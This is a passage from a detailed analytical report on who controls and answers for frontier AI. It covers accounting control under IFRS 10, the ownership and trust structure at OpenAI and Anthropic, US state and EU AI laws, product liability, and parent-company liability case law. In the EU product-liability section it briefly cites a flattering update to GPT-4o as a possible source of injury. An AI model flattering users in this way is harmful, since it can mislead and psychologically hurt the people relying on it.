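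The standard applies these factors to a series of fund managers, all paid market rates.

| Manager's own investment | Fees | Investors' power to remove the manager | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the fund | 1% of net assets | None, but the fund's mandate is narrow | Agent |
| 2% of the fund | 1% of assets, and 20% of profits if they reach a target | Only for breach of contract | Agent |
| 20% of the fund | As above | Only for breach of contract | May be a principal |
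| 20% of the fund | As above | An independent board reappoints the manager each year, and others could do the job | Agent |
| 35% of the equity, which takes the first losses | 1% of assets, and 10% of profits above a target | A simple majority of many scattered investors, without cause | Principal |

Two managers in the table have the same investment and fees and differ only in the investors' rights. One is an agent because a board can replace it every year. The investors' right to remove the other applies only after a breach of contract, so it is protective and does not make that manager an agent.

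The manager with 35% of the equity shows that the size of an investment can be a poor measure of exposure to losses. Equity paid for only 10% of the vehicle's assets, and debt paid for the rest. If the assets cost $100 million, the manager has invested $3.5 million. But the equity absorbs the first $10 million of losses, so the manager bears 35 cents of every dollar lost until the equity is gone. A manager with $10 million in an ordinary $100 million fund bears only 10 cents of every dollar lost, despite investing almost three times as much. The investors in the debt-financed vehicle can remove its manager, but there are so many of them that this right carries little weight.

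Someone with a duty to serve others can still be a principal rather than an agent. In another example, the sponsor of a financing vehicle must act in the best interests of all its investors. The sponsor also keeps any leftover profit and covers losses of up to 5% of the vehicle's assets, after the businesses that sold those assets have borne their share. The sponsor in this example is a principal and controls the vehicle.

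### One controller or none

At most one party can control an entity under IFRS 10. If two companies must agree on decisions about the entity's relevant activities, neither controls it, and each accounts for its own interest under other standards. By contrast, two equal parents of a joint venture would each have control under EU merger law. If liability for harm followed IFRS 10, two companies could avoid liability by sharing power equally.

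An investor must reassess control whenever its power, its returns or the link between them changes. It can gain control without doing anything, for example when another party's right to block its decisions expires. It can also lose control if it stops receiving any returns, even if its power stays the same. A change in market conditions matters only if it alters one of the three elements or the relationship between principal and agent.

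A company that controls another does not always have to consolidate it. An investment entity, such as a fund that invests other people's money only for financial gain and tracks its investments at fair value, generally reports its subsidiaries as investments. The IASB added this exception in 2012. A private equity fund with all the votes in an AI developer might therefore leave the developer's debts out of its accounts, even though the same votes would create a presumption of decisive influence if the developer joined a cartel.

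### How Microsoft, SoftBank and Meta report their interests

Most large AI companies report under US accounting rules, which have two tests for control, while IFRS 10 has one. The first test applies if the entity is a variable interest entity (VIE). Broadly, this is an entity whose shareholders have invested too little to finance it without further support, or whose shareholders lack an owner's usual power, exposure to losses or right to gains. A VIE must be consolidated by its "primary beneficiary", the party that has power over the activities that most affect the VIE's economic performance and whose share of its losses or benefits could be significant. For other companies, a majority of the votes usually decides control. The investor with 48% of the votes, when thousands of scattered shareholders hold the rest, would therefore have control under IFRS 10 but usually not under the US voting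 test. Under the VIE test, a right to remove the decision maker generally counts only if one party can exercise it alone.

Microsoft reports its stake in OpenAI under the equity method, which is for investors with significant influence but no control. It records its share of OpenAI's profits and losses but does not add OpenAI's assets and debts to its own. OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September 2025, and OpenAI's restructuring produced a gain of $7.6 billion in the next quarter. This accounting treatment fits the CMA's finding of influence without control, though the CMA and Microsoft's accountants applied different tests.

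SoftBank reports under IFRS, so IFRS 10 applies to it. It holds its OpenAI shares through SoftBank Vision Fund 2, which one of its subsidiaries manages. SoftBank consolidates the fund because it directs the fund's investments and earns returns that vary with their performance, like the managers with large stakes in their own funds in the standard's examples. It does not consolidate OpenAI. Instead, it records the fund's stake at estimated market value and includes changes in that value in its profit or loss. A rise in OpenAI's valuation can therefore greatly improve SoftBank's results for a year even if SoftBank made no decisions about OpenAI's models that year.

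Data centres are harder to classify than shareholdings. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl announced a joint venture to build Hyperion, a data centre campus in Louisiana, at a cost of about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the entire campus, initially for four years, with options to extend. It has also guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus has lost too much value, Meta must pay the venture, up to a cap.

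Meta treats the venture as a VIE but does not consolidate it, saying it lacks the power to direct the activities that most affect the venture's economic performance. This is plausible if those activities are financing the campus, selling it and finding another tenant, since Blue Owl's funds presumably have more say over them. It is less convincing if the most important decision is whether Meta stays, because Meta makes that decision alone and few other companies could fill a campus of that size.

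The guarantee exposes Meta to large losses, but that exposure does not count as power under either set of rules. Under IFRS 10, a commitment to keep an entity operating as planned may indicate power but does not establish it by itself. The tenant decides which models to train in the buildings, regardless of who consolidates them.

### Anthropic's power and money

Anthropic has separated power from financial returns more thoroughly than OpenAI has. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, describes five classes of shares.

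| Class | Holders | Votes | Financial rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the co-founders, among others | One per share | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On certain limited matters | None |
| F | A company organised by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust does not choose | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None unless the law requires it | Yes |
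| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |

Classes F and T consist of a single share each. The trust has five trustees when all its seats are filled, none of whom may have a financial interest in the company. In October, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) reported that the trust chooses four of the seven directors and can stop company decisions. The charter in force before the flotation suggests that it stops them indirectly. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the trust receives advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model, and could presumably use its directors to prevent them. The trust was entitled to a board majority but did not have one at the time, because one of its four board seats was vacant and the chief executive could break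 a tie.

If most of the founders cannot agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the founders will largely run Anthropic for as long as their share lasts.

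After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, worth about $161 billion and $147 billion at the offer price, according to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026). Amazon also holds convertible notes that would raise its stake to 23.6% if it converted them all. A 12% ownership cap, which Amazon chose not to waive, limits how many it can convert at a time. The cap is evidently measured against a wider count of shares, since Amazon already owns more than 12% of those outstanding. Google accepted a similar restriction. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reports that Google's agreement to buy another $10 billion of shares allowed for a smaller purchase, with a note covering the rest, if the full one would have exceeded an ownership threshold.

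Amazon would get no ordinary votes even if it converted all its notes, because they convert into Class N shares. These generally become voting shares only when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. By contrast, the convertible debt in IFRS 10's example would let an investor with a third of the votes raise its share to 60%.

Amazon and Google also have commercial ties to Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and these arrangements let the three companies see its prices and terms. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. Rijo (2026) says in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's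 $42bn chip notes* that Anthropic has blacked out these targets in the published contracts.

The chip company Broadcom is exposed in another way, because it has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of cash rent for chips. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt, but notes issued during a "Breach Period" carry 13%. Under IFRS 10, even this interest is a variable return, but a creditor's rights to protect its loan do not give it power over the borrower.

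The accounts record the investors' gains but do not treat any investor as a parent. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. The convertible notes that Anthropic issued to Amazon have a face value of $6.2 billion. According to Cape Fear Advisors, before the flotation Amazon carried these notes at $146.2 billion and Anthropic carried them at $130.5 billion. Neither valuation depends on whether Amazon has any say in what Anthropic trains.

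### Applying IFRS 10 to Anthropic

Anthropic does not report under IFRS, but applying the standard to it shows what the definition of control would miss. Amazon and Google have very large variable returns from Anthropic and supply services it needs, which suggests more than a passive interest. But the public documents do not show that either can direct Anthropic's relevant activities, and without that power neither controls the company under the standard, regardless of its returns.

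The founders have both votes and a financial stake. According to the October filing, each of the seven owned about 240 million Class A shares. Together they hold roughly 13% of the company after the flotation, though they have pledged to give most of that away. But their special share elects only the directors the trust does not choose. If they need the employees' votes to overrule the trust, they can't direct the company alone. They might still have control if the employees counted as "de facto agents", people the founders can direct to act on their behalf. Employment by a company the founders manage is some evidence of this, but it doesn't prove that thousands of people would vote as instructed.

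The trust, by contrast, elects most of the board, which is normally enough for power, but its share carries no financial rights, so it appears to have no variable returns. On these facts, Anthropic would probably have no controller under IFRS 10.

Nasdaq's rules do not require a financial interest for control, so they lead to a different answer. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company". Anthropic has used the exemption this status gives it to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating and governance committee, which would otherwise have to be independent.

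When the trust appointed the economist Ben Bernanke as a trustee, Anthropic (2026) described the trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, and stressed that the trustees own no equity. This restriction is meant to make them independent, but under IFRS 10 it also means they do not have control.

The OpenAI Foundation is a similar body, but it probably meets all three conditions because it has a large shareholding in OpenAI Group and the right to appoint its board. If it gave away its shares and every other financial interest but kept that right, it would no longer have control under IFRS 10, even though its ability to halt an unsafe model would be unchanged.

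IFRS 10 still works as an accounting standard, because consolidated accounts show investors and lenders which assets and debts belong together economically. If the trust had to consolidate Anthropic, its accounts would show more than a hundred billion dollars of assets from which the trustees could never benefit. The standard is unsuitable only if lawmakers use it to decide who should be held responsible for an AI model.

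A broader definition of returns would partly fix the problem. IPSAS 35, the equivalent standard for governments and other public bodies, uses variable "benefits" instead, which include non-financial ones such as progress towards the body's own objectives. Under that definition, the trust could have control because Anthropic's conduct advances or damages the trust's mission.

The wider definition would still look for the one party that directs the company's most important activities, which may have little to do with safety. A body that could block a dangerous release, but had no say over budgets, research or appointments, would at most prevent another party from having control. Power over the board also does not guarantee close attention to safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk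 committee, which in October consisted of two directors, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. Accountants would not identify the committee as a controller, because they treat it as part of the company.

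## Whom do AI and product liability laws hold responsible?

Most laws on AI assign responsibility according to what a party did, such as training the model, selling it under its own name, changing it or using it at work. Accountants, by contrast, look for the one party that directs a company. Under the AI laws, a party's owners matter mainly when applying a law requires measuring the party's size.

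### California: whoever started the training

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the first American state law specifically on frontier AI, in September 2025. It applies to a "frontier developer", defined in the text at Counsel Stack as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning.

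A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts the training run, because intending to use that much compute is enough. Owning the chips or putting up the money does not make anyone a developer. If OpenAI's staff start a run on Microsoft's machines, OpenAI is the developer of that model and Microsoft presumably is not. But "initiated" is broader than "trained" and might also cover a parent company whose board orders a run that a subsidiary carries out. The definition does not specify whether approving the budget counts as initiating a run.

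California requires every frontier developer to publish a report on a new model by the time the model is released, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A large frontier developer must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. A company that only resells another developer's model has none of these duties, and neither does a hospital that uses it.

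An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. Critics called this requirement technically infeasible and an obstacle to open-source development. Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. SB 53 makes developers explain how they manage risks but does not require them to keep any power over a model after its release.

### Affiliates, and a missing definition

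A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. The statute's definitions do not explain what "control" means.

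A court would probably borrow a definition of control from outside SB 53. The obvious candidate is American securities regulations, which define an affiliate in almost the same words as SB 53 and define control as the power to direct a company's management and policies through votes, a contract or other means. However, SB 53's definitions do not refer to those regulations.

The choice of definition could decide whether a company must publish a risk plan. Suppose two large technology companies each own half of a joint venture that trains a frontier model and has not yet sold anything. Under EU merger law both parents would have control, so their revenue would count and the venture would be large enough to need a plan. The venture would be exempt under IFRS 10, because neither parent would have control.

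When a parent's revenue counts, it increases the subsidiary's duties but does not make the parent a developer. The revenue of an investor without control does not count, so a new developer with no sales could raise billions of dollars from minority investors and still not qualify as a large developer.

The compute threshold also leaves unclear who is responsible when two companies train the same model in turn. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25. The total, 1.1 × 10^26, is over the limit, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, and neither company did so alone. A regulator could argue that under the statute the original run counts along with later modifications, which would make the second company responsible. That reading serves the law's purpose better, since otherwise nobody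 would have to report on the model.

### New York asks who the owners are

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses California's definitions of a frontier developer, a large frontier developer and an affiliate, and also leaves "control" undefined. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers that break the rules can face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

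New York's definition of a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", a phrase missing from California's definitions. A developer and a partner that planned and carried out a training run together might therefore count as one developer, even if they never set up a joint company. A company that only lent the developer money or rented it machines would probably not be included, because it would not be acting together with the developer to train the model.

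The Act also requires large developers to disclose their owners. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), if a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer must list everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it. It must also list anyone who held that much in the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the threshold for current owners rises to 50%.

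OpenAI, which is still private, would have to list the Foundation, Microsoft and SoftBank. Anthropic would probably have nobody to list, because Amazon and Google each own far less than half of it, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, has no financial interest in it. The omission of large shareholders is less serious because securities law already requires public companies to disclose them. But New York's regulator would not learn from the 50% rule who chooses Anthropic's board.

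Appearing on the list does not make an owner responsible for anything. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, though it preserves their rights under other laws. It also lets a large developer argue that somebody else caused the harm.

A developer can still have duties after others change its model. When Hochul signed the original version of New York's RAISE Act, she described terms for incidents involving a model that an "unaffiliated third party" had modified. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the developer could describe the limits of its knowledge in its report. This concession is sensible because a developer that has published its weights may know only what has been publicly reported about the modification.

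Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). All three states focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

### Providers and deployers in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 divides responsibility among several parties. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company that puts a system into service under its own name, including for its own use, is also a provider. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work.

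The phrase "has it developed" covers a company that commissions a model from a contractor and sells it as its own. When a consortium builds a model, the coordinator is usually the provider under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, though the consortium itself may be the provider instead.

Several parties can have roles in the same product. If a hospital rents an advice service built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the software company that built the service is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. If the hospital builds the service itself and runs it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer of the system.

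A deployer's duties are lighter. For a high-risk system, it must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and watch how it performs. Under Article 25, a deployer or anyone else takes on the provider's much heavier duties for a high-risk system if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system
- substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk
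- changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk

A hospital that used a general chatbot to decide which emergency patients to treat first could become a provider under the third rule, even if it never altered the software. The original provider would then no longer be responsible for that system under the Act. It would normally have to give the hospital information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. In that case, the hospital could have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

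### One third of the compute

Article 25 concerns systems. For general-purpose models, the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, and the Act classes the original model as posing systemic risk, the threshold is instead one third of 10^25 operations, the amount of training compute above which the Act presumes such a risk.

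Few companies that modify the largest models will reach the threshold. If the original model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, the modification must take more than 10^26, which would be a frontier training run by itself under California's law. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the threshold at first.

The rule is easy to apply, and it spares thousands of small companies that fine-tune models from documenting them as if they had built them. But compute is a poor measure of danger, because a company can remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under the guidelines, that would not make the company the model's provider, though it might still be the provider of a system it built from the altered model.

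### Whose turnover sets the fine?

The Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover", whichever is higher. This appears to mean the provider's own turnover rather than that of its corporate group. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could then be fined up to €300 million. If it belonged to a group with a turnover of €250 billion and the whole group's turnover counted, the limit would be €7.5 billion.

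For most other offences, including banned uses of AI, the Act refers to the turnover of an "undertaking", which it does not define. The EU's data protection regulation uses the same word for its fines. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice held that the word has its competition-law meaning in that regulation, so the maximum fine is based on the turnover of the whole economic unit. The AI Act could naturally be read the same way, but the case for doing so is weaker because only the data protection regulation expressly refers to competition law in its preamble.

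To make a parent company pay as well, the Commission would have to treat the provider as a single economic unit that includes the parent, as it did with X and its owners. But unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act defines a provider, which must be a "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body". This leaves less room to treat several companies as one provider.

### What "manufacturer's control" means

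The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), on liability for defective products, partly determines who must compensate a patient harmed by an AI system, which the AI Act does not do. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier ones. Product Law Perspective warns that a later substantial modification can bring an older product under the new rules. A model that its developer updates every few weeks could come under them quite soon.

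Under the Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software is a product even if it runs only on the supplier's machines. The manufacturer is whoever develops a product, has it designed or manufactured, or presents itself as the maker by putting its name on it. According to the preamble, manufacturers include providers under the AI Act.

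Article 4(5) defines "manufacturer's control" through what the manufacturer does, allows or is able to do:

- It integrates, connects or supplies a component, including a software update, or it "authorises or consents to" somebody else's doing so.
- It modifies the product, or it authorises or consents to somebody else's modification.
- It has "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades", directly or through a third party.

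Under the preamble, a product stays within the manufacturer's control after its sale if the manufacturer can supply updates, even if it never does. The definition does not mention shares, votes or board seats. It is the clearest definition of control of an activity in the laws discussed here.

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that a defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. Under Article 11(2), it loses this defence if the defect is due to any of these within its control: software or an update, a related digital service, a substantial modification, or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the new rules, if an update like OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o caused a medically recognised psychological injury, the developer could not avoid liability by showing that the model had been safe when it first launched.

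The text of Article 11(2) does not support Product Law Perspective's reading that it limits a different defence, namely that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time. Software manufacturers can still use that defence unless a member state removes it, but they must take account of what science could reveal for as long as the product stays within their control. A developer that keeps an old model running must therefore keep up with research on its dangers.

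### Hosted models and released weights

A developer that hosts its model can change it for every customer at once, so the model clearly remains within its control. If customers fine-tune the model through the developer's own service, the developer has also authorised their modifications and may be liable for defects they introduce. The AI Act takes almost the opposite approach to high-risk systems, treating a company that makes a substantial modification as the provider in place of the original one.

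The customer may be liable as well. A hospital that offers an advice service under its own name is likely to count as the service's manufacturer, while OpenAI is the manufacturer of a component, the model. If a defect in the model makes the service defective, a patient can recover the full amount from either the hospital or OpenAI. OpenAI could avoid liability by proving that the hospital's design or instructions caused the defect. If the OpenAI company that makes the model is outside the EU, the patient can also claim against the importer or OpenAI's authorised representative in the EU.

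Released weights are harder to classify.

| Question | Hosted model | Released weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer correct a defect? | Yes, for everyone | Only for users who install the new version |
| Has it authorised users' modifications? | Yes, if it offers fine-tuning | Perhaps, through the licence |
| Is it liable for a defect that an unauthorised user adds? | Possibly, if the lack of a safety update let the defect arise | Probably not |
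| Could the open-source exemption apply? | Rarely | Yes, if the release is not commercial |

Under the preamble, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection with another product merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. An open licence, however, expressly permits people to modify the model, so on the wording alone the developer seems to have authorised whatever the licence allows. But the developer does not know who has the weights or what they have done with them, and calling that control stretches the term a long way. Courts will have to decide whether it counts. A licence that forbids removing the safeguards would help the developer.

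Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially becomes a manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee, and changes the hazard or increases the risk. Removing a model's safeguards could meet this test even if it took little compute. A company could therefore be the manufacturer of a modified model without being its provider under the AI Act.

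The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software, but the software's author is not. Supply is commercial if the supplier charges a price or collects personal data for most purposes. It is less certain whether a company acts commercially when it gives away weights to attract customers to its paid services.

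A third party's misconduct does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was also defective. Someone injured in an attack like the one at Florida State University would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect contributed to the injury, but the attacker's guilt would not reduce the compensation the developer owed.

### Three proposals in Congress

In late 2026, members of Congress were working on three major proposals for federal regulation of frontier AI: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. None had become law by early December. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

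The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). One of its sponsors, Representative Lori Trahan, has since put forward a revised version. The July text, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a frontier developer almost exactly as California does. Its two higher tiers both count money that affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months.

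| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

A developer has to meet both conditions. One that spent $20 billion on training but earned nothing would be in neither tier, unless an affiliate had enough revenue.

The July text does not define control either. Its definition of an affiliate covers an entity that controls another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this includes a parent that owns a developer through a holding company but excludes one that owns it directly. This is surely a drafting mistake, since it would let a group reduce its duties by removing a layer of companies.

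Ownership would matter in two other ways. A developer could not hire an auditor if either had a financial interest in the other. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, large developers would also have to disclose their beneficial owners to the Commerce Department, and their names would go on a public register. Like New York's rule, this would identify the owners to the government without giving them duties.

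The July bill also treats releasing a model's weights as a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new risk assessment necessary. The developer would therefore have to reconsider the risks when it released the weights and gave up much of its power to correct them.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a developer, by contrast, does not mention the decision to release a model.

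The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November. The announcement from Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), describes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers over frontier models. The duties fall on "frontier labs", with no mention of their investors or cloud suppliers. According to Transformer, the draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That would go beyond the state laws, which mostly impose accountability rather than liability, but the developer would still pay.

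### Owners and funders

Defining the responsible party by what it does has practical advantages. A regulator can usually find out who trained or sold a model without reading shareholder agreements, and the company that did so has the test results and can act on them. Investors know that buying shares will not give them duties they cannot perform. But in a group like OpenAI's, someone still has to establish which of the companies trained the model.

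The approach works less well when the important decision comes from outside the operating company. An investor might make its next payment conditional on a release date that leaves too little time for testing. A parent company might cut its subsidiary's safety budget, or a cloud supplier might threaten to withdraw compute unless the developer launches a product. None of them would have trained the model or sold it under its own name, so most of these laws would impose no duties on them.

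Some of the definitions could be read more broadly. A parent company that ordered a training run may have "initiated" it under California law, and one that commissioned a product from its subsidiary may have "had it developed" under EU law. Close partners might be acting in concert under New York law. Each of these phrases requires some part in making or supplying the model, so an owner that only set the budget and appointed the managers would probably not meet any of them.

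The gap matters most when the operating company cannot pay. The Product Liability Directive forbids manufacturers to limit their liability to injured people by contract, and it sets no financial ceiling. If the manufacturer is insolvent, however, the directive gives victims no claim against its shareholders. It allows but does not require member states to compensate victims through compensation schemes, preferably without public money.

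## When do courts hold one company liable for a system another runs?

Someone who cannot collect damages from the company that runs a product may ask a court to make that company's parent, investor or supplier pay. Few courts have considered such claims about AI, so the main precedents come from chemicals, mining and oil.

### Who ran the plant?

In 1965 the American food company CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, set up a wholly owned subsidiary to buy a chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. The plant had been polluting the soil and groundwater for years and continued to. CPC sold the subsidiary in 1972, and the buyer went bankrupt in 1977, leaving thousands of leaking drums of waste. The US government planned a cleanup costing tens of millions of dollars. In 1989 it sued CPC and others under CERCLA, a 1980 law that makes anyone who "owned or operated" a polluting facility pay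 to clean it up.

The trial court held the parent company, CPC, liable because it had chosen the subsidiary's board, filled senior posts with its own officials and taken an active part in the business. An appeals court disagreed by seven votes to six. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected both courts' reasoning and distinguished two ways a parent can be liable.

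Under the first, known as piercing the corporate veil, a court disregards the separation between two companies and holds the parent liable for what its subsidiary did. This requires some misuse of the corporate form, especially fraud. Electing the directors and writing the bylaws do not justify it, because these are normal powers of a shareholder. Neither does having the same people on both boards. The appeals court had found no such misuse by CPC. In EU competition law, by contrast, Akzo Nobel's full ownership of its subsidiaries was enough to create a presumption against it.

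The second is direct liability, which covers what the parent's own people did. Anyone who operates a polluting facility is liable under CERCLA, and the Court said this would include even a saboteur who sneaked in at night to release poisons. A parent can therefore be liable even if its subsidiary owns the plant. But to count as an operator, the parent must "manage, direct, or conduct operations specifically related to pollution", such as disposing of waste or deciding how to comply with environmental rules.

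The trial court had asked whether CPC ran the subsidiary, but the Supreme Court held that it should have asked whether CPC ran the plant. If running the subsidiary were enough for direct liability, a plaintiff could make any active parent pay without proving that it had misused the corporate form. That would largely abolish limited liability for parents of polluters, and nothing in CERCLA showed that Congress intended this. A parent that tells the plant's staff where to dump waste operates the plant even if it ignores the rest of the business, while a parent that approves every budget and appoints every manager but leaves waste disposal to the staff does not.

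Shared directors complicate this distinction. When someone holds posts at both companies, courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when handling its affairs, and the plaintiff must prove otherwise. G. R. D. Williams, CPC's director of governmental and environmental affairs, had no post at the subsidiary, but the trial court found that he had issued directives on how it should respond to regulators. The Supreme Court thought this might make CPC an operator and sent the case back for further examination of Williams's role. It explained that monitoring a subsidiary's performance, supervising its budget and setting general policies are ordinary oversight. A parent goes beyond that when its agent's actions at the facility are "eccentric under accepted norms of parental oversight."

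Later courts have had to decide how much involvement makes a parent company liable. In the *Trinity* case, a federal appeals court repeated that the parent's role must concern pollution, not just any work at the site, according to Taft's *Trinity, the Corporate Form and How to Avoid Parent-Subsidiary CERCLA Liability*. In a more recent air-pollution case, the court relied on contracts under which parent companies provided services to their subsidiaries. It held that such an agreement allowed one parent to exercise actual control over pollution-control activities, according to K&L Gates' *Sharing is Daring* (2025). The court refused to rule out the parents' liability, but left them free to prove at trial that they lacked the necessary control. AI groups may well have similar contracts, since one company in a group can employ the engineers who work on a model that another owns.

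No American law makes the "operator" of an AI model liable for the harm the model causes, so a court could not apply CERCLA's definition directly. But the principle that a company is liable for the acts of its own agents is much older than CERCLA and applies to other kinds of harm. For an AI developer's parent company, the corresponding question would be whether the parent's own people chose the safety tests, removed a safeguard or approved the release.

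At OpenAI, the hats presumption would protect the Foundation when directors who sit on both boards act for the Group. Zico Kolter's position is different because he chairs the Foundation's safety committee and was to be only an observer on the Group's board. If he told the Group's engineers which tests to skip, his role would resemble Williams's. The Foundation could reply that its governing documents require close attention to safety, so his involvement is not "eccentric". The judgment refers to accepted norms of corporate behaviour, which suggests that one group's unusual rules would not decide the question, but the Court was not considering a parent with such rules.

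### Parents that supervise or advise

English judges have reached a similar position through the law of negligence, but they count weaker forms of involvement toward liability. Small's *Duty of care* reports that 1,826 Zambian villagers and other citizens sued Vedanta, a mining company incorporated in England, and its Zambian subsidiary in July 2015. They alleged that the subsidiary's copper mine had polluted their water. The UK Supreme Court decided in April 2019 that the case could proceed in England.

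A parent does not owe a duty of care to people its subsidiary harms merely because it is the parent, as the law firm White & Case explains. Ownership shows only that the parent had an opportunity to get involved, according to RPC's *Duty of care can exist between parent company and third parties*. What matters is whether, and how, it went on to "take over, intervene in, control, supervise or advise" the people running the activity that did the harm. Ashfords' *When may a parent company be liable* gives three examples of conduct that could create a duty:

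- issuing group guidelines that contain systemic errors
- taking steps to make sure that subsidiaries follow the group's policies
- claiming publicly to supervise subsidiaries without actually doing so

The last example would cover a parent's failure to act. A company that published a reassuring account of its safety committee might owe a duty because of that account, even if the committee never met. But under *Bestfoods*, a parent that did nothing at the plant would not be an operator, whatever it had told the public.

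The UK Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to Shell in February 2021. About 50,000 people from the Ogale and Bille communities in Nigeria alleged that oil spills from a Shell subsidiary had contaminated their groundwater, according to ESCR-Net's *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v. Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)*. The Court of Appeal had stopped the claim against the parent because it found no arguable case that Shell controlled the subsidiary's operations. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling. The lower courts had wrongly conducted a "mini-trial" of the evidence at an early stage instead of asking only whether the claim had a real prospect of success, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Liability of parent companies* explains.

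McCorquodale (2021), in *Okpabi v Shell*, reads the judgment as holding that a parent's duty depends on its level of involvement in management rather than on control. A parent with every vote might therefore owe no duty if it left an operation alone, and one that had given up formal authority might owe a duty if it still advised the managers.

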